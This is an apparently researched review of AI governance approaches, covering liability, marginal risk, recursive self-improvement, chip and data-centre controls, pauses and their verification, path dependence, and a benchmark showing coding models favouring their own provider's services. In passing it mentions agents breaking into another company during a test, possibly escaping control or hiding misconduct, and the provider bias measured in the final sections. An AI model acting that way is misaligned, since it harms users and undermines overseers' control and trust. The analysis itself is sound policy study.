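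Lawsuits come after the harm, but they can change later conduct. Nora Freeman Engstrom and Lisa Qian drew on settlement agreements, internal company records and nearly ninety interviews. As Legal Theory Blog's *Engstrom & Qian on How Tort Law Drives Change* (2026) reports, they found that lawsuits also reveal hidden risks, prompt legislators to act and bind companies to new rules.

This view is compatible with regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose the more aggressive AI safety laws, such as the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but their argument leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship.

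Rules for each use also have to keep up with the tools. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes adaptive governance as an answer to an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. A public body would sort its uses of AI by the type of risk, the sector and how easily it could reverse a mistake. It would agree on "if-then" triggers in advance and review all of this every three or six months. For example, a benefits office might let an agent draft decisions but have it stop automatically if wrongful refusals pass a set rate. The scheme should work whether AI progress slows or speeds up. Xavier has not tested it in practice, and the trigger in this example would work only if someone counted the wrongful refusals.

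### Marginal risk

Whether this view would allow stricter measures depends on a system's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose attackers now carry out 100 serious break-ins a year, and a new model would raise the number to 110. The marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year, so even a perfect ban on the model would leave the other 100.

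Kapoor and Narayanan apply this reasoning to software flaws in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For years, fuzzers have found flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails, and symbolic execution engines have done so by working out which inputs lead down each path in the code. Both search on a scale no person can match and are free to download. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should need extraordinary measures if society has already absorbed tools like these.

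The answer depends on what one counts as existing tools. If each new model adds 10% to what was possible before, every release looks modest, but after eight releases 100 break-ins become about 214. The answer also depends on the user. A coding agent may add little for an expert who already runs fuzzers but a lot for a beginner who could never have used them. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan were more worried. They wrote that agents might soon make cyberattacks widespread, and that the evidence for this was strong enough to warrant urgent action.

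### The "self" in recursive self-improvement

Automated AI research could shorten the first stage, invention, and perhaps the later ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that AI systems have a "self" that could do the improving. Much of their recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. A program marks the model's answers, and training reinforces the kind of text that led to correct ones. This works well for code and mathematics, but something has to supply the marks and change the marking scheme when it stops being useful, and so far people have done much of both. Salvaggio expects that without varied input from outside, the loop would amplify its own output, like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker.

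His main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build and run experiments, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed, and they did not start again. Kapoor and colleagues cite the same result and say the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing.

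AlphaEvolve fits this account, since its users typically write the code that scores its programs. The training of GPT-6 Astra fits less well, because other models did a significant part of the supervising. Salvaggio's argument also works better against a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, than against a fast loop that includes them. He reports an estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that Anthropic made two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year, mostly because of AI assistance. He notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, withheld the most useful evidence from publication and was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. But a company could progress as fast as METR estimates without any system improving itself unaided, and could still leave everyone outside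 it behind, as in CSET's "expanding pie" model.

### Objections and tests

The stages of diffusion protect people least against attackers. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that someone who wants to cause harm need not wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the economy but thinks that AI's unexpected abilities justify exceptional restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose strengthening defences now, since these will be needed whichever model the attackers use. *Radical Optionality* identifies time as the difficulty with this, arguing that governments need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI and so cannot wait for it to arrive. That is a good reason to start on resilience, but it leaves open what should protect people in the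 meantime.

Some uses also fall outside every regulator's remit. Regulators cover products such as medical devices, aircraft and financial products, but not an agent that breaks into another company during a test. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that American state laws may not cover events like the Hugging Face break-in, and that the European duty to report them has important gaps. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) adds that AI risks arise from interactions between capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, whereas arms control and export rules deal with separate technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan would fill part of the gap with liability and with standards for how AI companies run themselves. This sensibly extends their view, but it moves some governance from the point of use back to the developer.

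Agents might also speed up adoption. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not learn any task a person does, including managing other AIs. Companies could record people at work and train AI on the recordings. If agents could redesign a firm's routines and retrain its staff, organisations might no longer slow adoption down. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic has grown rapidly, which offers some support for this, but programmers can test code quickly, and their employer built the tool. Agents cannot make patients in a clinical trial recover faster, and hospital managers may have good reasons not to hand over decisions for which they are liable.

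Evidence could settle some of this. The view would be seriously weakened if hospitals, banks and airlines handed consequential work to AI within months, without the long reorganisation that electricity required. A disaster with no smaller incidents before it would count against the continuity hypothesis, as would the discovery that agents had been hiding serious misconduct for a long time. If agents escaped from a company that had properly applied the known control methods, the case for relying on control would be much weaker. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research with newer models, and if those models succeeded, one of the main reasons to doubt recursive self-improvement would be gone. The original essay also predicts that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can forecast about world events. AI systems that far outperformed the best human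 forecasters, rather than merely matching them, would contradict that prediction.

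## The view that they must be controlled or slowed at the source

Supporters of control at the source argue that governments and developers can act where companies build tool-making AI systems, even if nobody can list the systems' later uses in advance. They would rather set rules for a few laboratories and data centres than regulate thousands of products after their release. Some want only extra safeguards once a system passes a certain level of ability. Others want to slow AI research done by AI, and some want to pause or ban it.

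Supporters of limits on training worry mainly about successor models and about systems so capable that one bad use could do lasting damage. A limit on training would do nothing about a sales page that hides the yearly price, and little about most of the tools that today's models already write.

### Chips, data centres, developers and weights

A control point is a stage of production that few actors can bypass. A leading AI model has four: the advanced chips that do the calculations, the large data centres that hold the chips, the handful of companies able to train such a model, and the finished weights, which a developer can guard until someone releases or steals them.

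Chips get the most attention because they are physical, while programs can be sent across a border in seconds. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls computing power "a crucial, observable input" to AI development. Few companies can make the chips, and one state-of-the-art server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Counting chips also puts a ceiling on what their owner can do. The amount of calculation in a training run is roughly:

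number of chips × operations per second for each chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds

A company that runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 100 days at 40% of top speed performs about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Even at full speed, the same chips would need more than three years to perform 10^27. An inspector who knows only the number and type of chips can therefore rule out some projects without reading any code, but cannot tell what the chips are doing.

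IFP wants American chipmakers to track their customers so that the government can maintain a registry of AI chips. It also supports a bill that would require chips to confirm their location. Existing controls have gaps. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but have access to only about 10 times as much. The difference comes from approved sales, smuggling, foundries that may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through a cloud service in Thailand. A registry would therefore have to record who rents chips as well as who buys them.

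Controls on chips also lose much of their value if a rival can steal the finished model. IFP says AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models' weights. It recommends common security standards and a government prototype of a highly secure data centre, which the research institute RAND estimates would cost $37–50 million at the smallest useful scale.

### Precaution and differential development

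The case for acting before anyone has proved harm rests on the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration states a modest version of it, that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. A stronger version requires developers to show that a technology is safe before building or selling it.

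A well-known difficulty with the strong version is that delay can also do irreversible harm. If a cure arrives a year late, patients may die who would otherwise have lived. Precaution can justify acting on incomplete evidence, but it can't determine how long to wait.

Differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. This is hard to apply to AI, because a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help either to repair it or to exploit it. In that case, the order of access matters more than the order of invention. Developers can give defenders a new model some weeks before anyone else, and IFP thinks this can work in cybersecurity. It is less hopeful about biology, where attackers mainly lack information, which AI readily supplies, while defenders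 need factories, stockpiles and equipment.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

The mildest form of control at the source is a threshold. A developer or government decides in advance that if a system can do a particular thing, certain safeguards must follow. Until then, work continues as normal.

Nobody has yet agreed on thresholds for recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST)'s *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026) announced a project to find some, with an initial grant of $875,000. Its partner is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* also promises procedures for monitoring self-improving systems and raising the alarm. IST expects self-improvement to build up through many small gains in models, their tools and the software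 that connects agents. If so, each gain could stay below its threshold while the combination became dangerous.

Even the point at which recursive self-improvement begins is unclear. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only fully autonomous work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have used models for years to write code for the next generation, so a threshold based on the broad definition would already have been crossed. One based on the narrow definition might come too late to help.

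A Chinese proposal avoids some of this by looking at how much of the work AI does. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), whose title means "When AI begins to build itself", describes five levels:

1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and leave logs.
3. A system that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure gets limited resources and must pass outside tests.
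4. A system that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full recursive self-improvement without supervision is forbidden in principle, and any experiment needs the highest security and a joint international assessment.

The scheme also separates the stages of the loop, so that no system can propose a change, make it and judge the result. AlphaEvolve would probably belong on the second level, since a person usually supplies its scoring code. Claude, which leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research under supervision, looks more like the third. An auditor could check much of this from a company's records, which is an advantage over trying to measure intelligence. But "most of the research" is still vague, and a company might divide its tasks to stay on a lower level.

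Who sets the threshold also matters. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) noted that the leading companies had largely defined the existing thresholds themselves. They wrote that models were starting to approach these limits and that people would have to learn to refuse releases. A company that sets its own threshold, tests its own model and loses money by stopping has a reason to be lenient.

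### Pacing

A stronger proposal is to control the speed of AI research once AI does most of it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

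IFP examined the letter's reasoning and found evidence that companies are moving quickly towards automated research. It thought the claims about danger, and about pacing as the remedy, rested more on qualitative arguments. It also called the word "pacing" vague and proposed a definition in two steps. First, experts would specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Second, a company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI by running models for customers and building new applications, or researching safer models and better defences for society.

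Suppose a company uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for automated research and crosses a threshold. It might apply differential development by moving 20,000 of those 60,000 chips to serving customers, 10,000 to safety research and 10,000 to finding and repairing flaws in public software. No chips would be idle, and the company could still use the remaining 20,000 to improve its models. IFP says paced research might even improve AI much faster than today's research does.

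IFP's 23 recommendations prepare for such a decision without making it.

| Area | Recommendations | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies share data on how much research AI does; Congress requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal AI testing centre; clearer roles for agencies; better intelligence on foreign AI |
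| Risk guidelines | 1 | CAISI drafts thresholds and plans for moving resources |
| Verification | 6 | Test hardware, prize contests and a fully verifiable data centre |
| Resilience | 2 | Repair of widely used code; screening of DNA orders and early warning of epidemics |
| A longer American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them; protection of weights; more electricity and data centres |
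| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China and among countries with AI institutes |

Most of these recommendations would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless, which was one of IFP's criteria. IFP also wanted to target only serious and irreversible harms, in keeping with the milder version of precaution. But only one recommendation deals directly with the thresholds, and it leaves CAISI to write them. Until they are written, people who support pacing can still disagree about every case.

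### Pauses, bans and containment

Anthropic supports having the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of leading models, so that safety research and institutions can catch up. It expects it would use this option if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It has not promised to stop alone. It says a pause by one company could begin immediately but would mainly change who was in front.

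On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further and called for AI development to slow down now. He warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He also wanted independent auditors and global rules, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). President Trump was unmoved and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

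Statements like these are weak evidence that anyone will stop. According to Stuff, prominent researchers signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause on large-scale development. No pause followed, and investment in training grew. The 2026 statements are importantly different because they come from people who could slow their own companies, but those people still had not agreed on terms.

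The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants a more lasting limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He would allow "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it does not have all three. This limit would allow a system such as AlphaEvolve, which depends on people to set its problems, but would rule out a team of agents left to design its own successor.

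Aguirre proposes four measures. Developers would report all the computing power they use to train and run models. Governments would cap the amount used for each, by law and through security features in the chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for harm, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from liability. Finally, rules would become stricter as risk increased, and the most capable systems would need guarantees of safety before anyone developed them, which is the strong form of precaution.

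The cap on running models matters especially for tool-making, because much automated research consists of agents writing code and running many small experiments. A limit on single large training runs could fail to cover that work.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later joined Microsoft, uses the broader term containment. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he defines it as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. He admits that societies have almost never managed this with a general-purpose technology, and regards nuclear weapons as a partial exception. Only a few places make advanced chips, and he thinks this is useful mainly because limits there could give societies more time. He rejects a general halt because he thinks societies will need new technology to keep up their standard of living. His version of containment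 is therefore closer to permanent management than to a ban, and combines technical safety, audits, treaties and public pressure.

### What a credible pause would have to specify

Anthropic says several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it, who settles disputes and how each can prove it has stopped.

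The trigger for a pause must be something outsiders can observe, or each company will decide for itself whether it has been met. The condition for ending the pause needs equal care, because "until it is safe" could make the pause permanent and a fixed date could arrive before anyone has solved the problem. Whoever judges whether these conditions are met would need access to company secrets and enough independence to rule against a powerful government.

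The hardest part of limiting AI development is proving compliance. Anthropic compares this with verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's countries destroy missiles. It considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. A silo has one purpose, but a data centre can train a forbidden model on the same chips that were serving customers the day before. Satellites may locate the data centre without showing what it is being used for.

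IFP describes several ways to check that work:

- Meters could record a data centre's power use, which gives clues about whether it is training a model or serving customers.
- Secure features in the chips could confirm certain facts about how the owner uses them.
- A verifier could repeat a small random sample of calculations and compare the results with what the owner reported.
- A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether someone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

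An inspector can detect false reports by repeating a random sample of a data centre's jobs. If 1% of the reports are false and the inspector repeats 300 jobs, the chance of choosing at least one false report is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This works only if the owner has declared every job and every data centre. For undeclared sites, IFP would rely on spies, satellite and infrared images, and records of where chips went.

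None of these methods is mature. IFP says that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. It proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams that cheat. If targeted tools fail, governments might have to carry out mass inspections or shut down whole data centres, and pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

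### Rivals who keep going

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to study whether one party should start recursive self-improvement when another faces the same choice. He also argues that people lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

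Verification could change the outcome of the following simple game, which uses invented numbers. Two developers can each hold back or start. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one starts alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both start, each gets 1. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and get 1 instead of 3.

Suppose that inspectors catch a secret start with probability d, early enough for the rival to start as well. The cheat can then expect 4(1 − d) + d, which equals 4 − 3d. Holding back still gives 3, which is better whenever d is above one third, so verification does not have to be perfect. But if starting alone is worth 10, d must be above seven ninths, or about 78%. Inspectors need to be much better when a developer has more to gain from starting alone, and one who expects self-improvement to bring permanent dominance will expect to gain a great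 deal.

The payoffs also depend on what developers believe about the danger. If a developer thinks that starting without supervision would probably harm it, starting alone might be worth only 2. It would then hold back even without inspectors, as long as it trusted its rival to hold back too. Evidence about the risks therefore helps make a pause possible.

IFP's other answer is a longer American lead, so that American companies could slow down without falling behind. It estimated the lead over China at about eight months and thought it could grow, at best, to more than two years. That would take tighter chip controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. A longer lead would help only if companies used the time to be more cautious, and they might just as easily use it to move further ahead. Chinese officials could also doubt an offer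 to cooperate from a government that was trying to cut off their chips. IFP regards the controls as leverage for negotiating that cooperation, but it has no evidence yet that China would respond as hoped.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Any slowdown could delay new medicines and economic growth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, told developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). IFP replies that resources moved away from risky research could help more people use existing AI, and that a serious accident might provoke much cruder restrictions, such as a ban on new data centres. This is a good answer for benefits that current models can provide, but it does not help someone whose disease could be cured only with a more capable model. Delay therefore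 has to be justified by the size of the harm it avoids.

A slowdown could also protect the companies already in the lead. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the heads of the largest laboratories endorsed one within nine hours. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. These companies could bear licences and caps more easily than a newcomer could, and whoever enforced the rules would also gain power.

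IFP points out that uncontrolled automation could concentrate power too, because a company might keep far stronger models for itself than it sells. Moving computing power from internal research to customers would narrow that gap. It would not help countries subject to the chip controls, and seven of IFP's recommendations are meant to widen their disadvantage. The risk of concentration is a reason to prefer temporary limits, with outside judges and a clear end, over a permanent system of licences.

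### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Limits on chips weaken as training becomes more efficient. IFP says efficiency may be rising at least tenfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips for 100 days now would need 1,000 next year and 100 the year after. A hundred chips are much easier to hide than a large data centre. A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but would eventually have to inspect universities and ordinary businesses. Automated research might make this happen sooner by producing better training methods.

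Owners of many chips benefit from the same methods, so they would probably still reach each new level of ability first. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. IFP accepts this and wants defenders to use the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to hold for only a few months, but they would put the effort into defences instead of restrictions.

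A few months of preparation helps more against some threats than others. IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, by the end of 2026. That left American defenders about four months to prepare. In that time, engineers could repair many flaws in important software, but a country could not build new vaccine factories.

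## The view that early defaults decide later uses

Chip controls and pauses affect which AI systems exist. What a finished system does also depends on defaults that its developer chose and few users change, such as which programming language it uses when nobody names one. People who emphasise defaults think they make later uses partly foreseeable. For example, if a coding agent usually stores files with one cloud company, that company will probably end up holding the data of many applications the agent writes, even though nobody can list them all in advance.

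On this view, it matters who chooses the defaults. The few firms that develop the leading models can set one without a public hearing. They may even set one without deciding to, since a default can come from whatever was common in the training data.

Users can change a default, so it will determine later uses only if most people leave it alone or changing it becomes expensive. Economists call it path dependence when earlier choices alter the cost or likelihood of later ones, and lock-in when switching costs more than most users will pay.

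### Design as a kind of law

The American political theorist Langdon Winner gave an influential version of this view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He compared technical choices to laws, because both can set the terms of public life for generations. He argued that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that their equipment, investments and habits later fix the choice in place. Also in 1980, David Collingridge described much the same loss of freedom.

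One of Winner's examples is the tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It handled the fruit roughly, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty varieties. It also cost too much for small farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. Winner thought the research had favoured large growers at each step, without anyone plotting against the small farms.

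His more famous example is weaker. He repeated a claim that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who needed buses to reach the beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the authorities barred buses from the parkways anyway, so the height of the bridges is poor evidence of what Moses intended.

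The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied similar reasoning to software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He named four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture (how the physical or digital world is built). A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but cannot drive through a concrete barrier. In the 1990s, anyone could plug a computer into the University of Chicago's network anonymously, while Harvard admitted only registered machines and could trace their activity. Both networks used the same internet protocols, but their administrators made different choices. Lessig summed this up as "code is law". He also thought governments could regulate code by regulating the people who write it.

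Lessig wrote about software that people had designed for a particular purpose. A coding agent's defaults pass into programs that other people have to use, and the agent's developer and the person who asked for the program may never have thought about them. A hospital or an army that buys the finished program may never learn that the defaults could have been different.

This view can lead to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises recent forecasts of gradual AI catastrophe as deterministic in this sense. Jedlička argues that path dependence and lock-in will shape AI's spread, but so will political mobilisation and other reactions that can reverse a trend. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether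 to go through it. Defaults make that decision easy to miss, but people do sometimes notice and object. Anyone who bases a forecast on defaults therefore needs a reason to expect them to last.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where many people get cars at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road they use. At first they drive on both sides. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road at the right moment, can decide which side gets well ahead. Joining that side is then safer, and soon everyone does.

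Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, analyses two competing technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. For a user who prefers B:

value of A = a + s × (number of people who have adopted A)

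value of B = b + s × (number of people who have adopted B)

Here a and b measure how much the user likes each technology for its own sake, so b is larger than a. The gain from each earlier adopter is s. It might come from having more people to exchange files with, or from improvements that experience has made possible. The user switches to A when the first value exceeds the second, which happens when:

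A's lead in adopters > (b − a)/s

If the preference for B is 10 and the gain per adopter is 0.5, the threshold is 10/0.5 = 20. Once A is 21 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. Each of them lengthens the lead and gives the next person more reason to choose A, so B never gets another user.

Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns treats A's lead as a random walk, in which each new user moves the lead one step up or down until it reaches a threshold. Suppose the numbers above apply to both kinds of user, and that anyone who finds A and B equally valuable follows their natural preference. Each technology then wins half the time, after an average of 441 new users. If the first ten users all get A because it came with their computer, A's chance of winning rises to about 74%. If a default instead leads 55 in every 100 new users to favour A, A's chance rises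 to 98.5%.

Arthur concluded that nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand alone, which seems to count against the claim that defaults make later uses foreseeable. But the winner is so hard to predict in his model because the two kinds of user arrive in equal numbers. A firm that can change that ratio even slightly can be fairly confident of the outcome, and may know the likely winner long before its users do.

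The model leaves out several things that could prevent lock-in. Its users cannot wait or look ahead, and nobody owns either technology or can cut its price. Both technologies can also survive if the gains from further adoption level off. Hydroelectric power even gets more expensive as it spreads, because people use the best dam sites first. The model predicts that rivals will share the market in such cases.

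Lock-in can leave everybody worse off. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes a variant of Arthur's model in which technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while technology B is worth 4 at first and gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer chooses A because it is currently better. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had adopted it instead.

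### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington acquired the manufacturing rights in 1873 and finished the layout now known as QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and the main row of one rival layout had ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Even so, the industry had largely settled on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

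David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. People learned it on Remington's layout. A typist's training had to match the machine, so employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines as more typists learned the layout, and typists had more reason to learn it as employers bought more of those machines. Retraining a typist was expensive, and manufacturers could by then change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David called the result "standardization on the wrong system".

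*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak keyboard supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason by Liebowitz and Margolis, describes serious flaws in the Navy's report. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards and sped up by 75%, while eighteen who retrained on QWERTY sped up by 28%. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first and last tests, and the QWERTY group's from the averages of its first four and last four tests. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself. Ergonomic studies suggest that his keyboard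 is at most 2–6% more efficient than QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that markets often get stuck with a worse technology when a remedy is worth its cost. The owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that this only works if somebody can foresee that the technology will be better, which is often impossible when it is new. He adds that Liebowitz and Margolis showed only that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, not that they did, so David's account of how QWERTY won may still be right. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejects Liebowitz and Margolis's classification of such cases because it could mislead policy.

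The critics have the stronger argument about how much QWERTY slows its users. A gain of a few per cent in typing speed would hardly justify retraining the world's typists. But a default can last for a century without being a bad one, and its persistence alone makes the first choice important. How much harm a lasting default does depends on the case, and one that left passwords unprotected would be far more serious than an awkward keyboard.

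### Coding models that favour their own provider

Coding models offer a way to test this view, because some of the companies that make them also sell services that programs use. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, May 2026) introduced VIBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model writes code for its own company's services when other companies offer comparable ones.

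VIBench has 20 Python scenarios, such as storing files, translating text and sending messages between programs. Catal and colleagues checked official documentation to confirm that several companies offered a suitable service for each one. They tested ten models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. They counted OpenAI's models as affiliated with Microsoft too, because the two companies are partners. Three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI served as controls because their makers had no known ties to any service the benchmark counts.

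In the direct test, the models wrote code without using tools. Each scenario had four tasks, each with three kinds of prompt: a plain description, a program with gaps to fill, and a description with a list of suitable services. Each of the 13 models answered every prompt five times, producing 15,600 pieces of code. Software then searched the code for signs of each company's services. Its results matched human labels on 398 of 400 samples, though the researchers had refined the software on those same samples.

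For each scenario, they calculated:

bias = share of the model's code that uses its own company's services − average share for the three controls

A program that used two companies' services counted half for each. The final figure is an average over the scenarios, weighted by the number of outputs. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services 47.0% of the time. The controls used them 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of the time, an average of 28.2%. The bias was therefore 18.8 percentage points, the largest in the direct test. Six of the ten affiliated models had a statistically significant bias towards their own company, and two had a bias close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite were biased towards other companies, by 4.5 and 13.8 points respectively.

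The bias was generally larger when models worked as agents and each had to build a project of ten files. Four files matched the tasks in the direct test, two were helpers, and four did later jobs that did not depend on the service in the first file. In the messaging project, the later files summarised results, screened messages for unsafe content, translated them and stored records. Seven of the affiliated models could work as agents, and all seven favoured their own company.

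| Model | Company | Direct bias (points) | Agent bias (points) | First file uses own company | Own company's share of later files after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 | 75.6% | 90.3% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 | 56.5% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 | 40.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 | 52.3% | 51.2% |
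| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 | 27.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 | 4.3% | 14.3% |

The last column covers only the runs in which the first file used the company's own service. Qwen 3.6 Plus had just nine such runs, so its 77.8% is a rough figure. For example, in a project about searching a program's logs, Nova Pro, DeepSeek's model and xAI's model all began with Amazon's service. Nova Pro then used Amazon for all four later files, while the other two models did not use it again.

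### What the controls rule out

The controls address one innocent explanation, which is that any model that has learned from public code will often use services that are popular or well documented. This should raise the controls' share too, so subtracting that share removes the effect, though imperfectly, because three controls cannot represent every unaffiliated model. Catal and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with every possible selection from the three. All the significant positive results stayed positive, but their size varied. For example, the agent bias of Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 29.6 to 53.6 points.

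An agent might also stay with one company simply to keep a project consistent. To test this, the researchers looked at scenarios in which the controls had also put Google in the first file. Google accounted for 45.2% of the controls' later files and 91.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Of the five affiliated models that allowed such a comparison, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed with their own company significantly more than the controls did.

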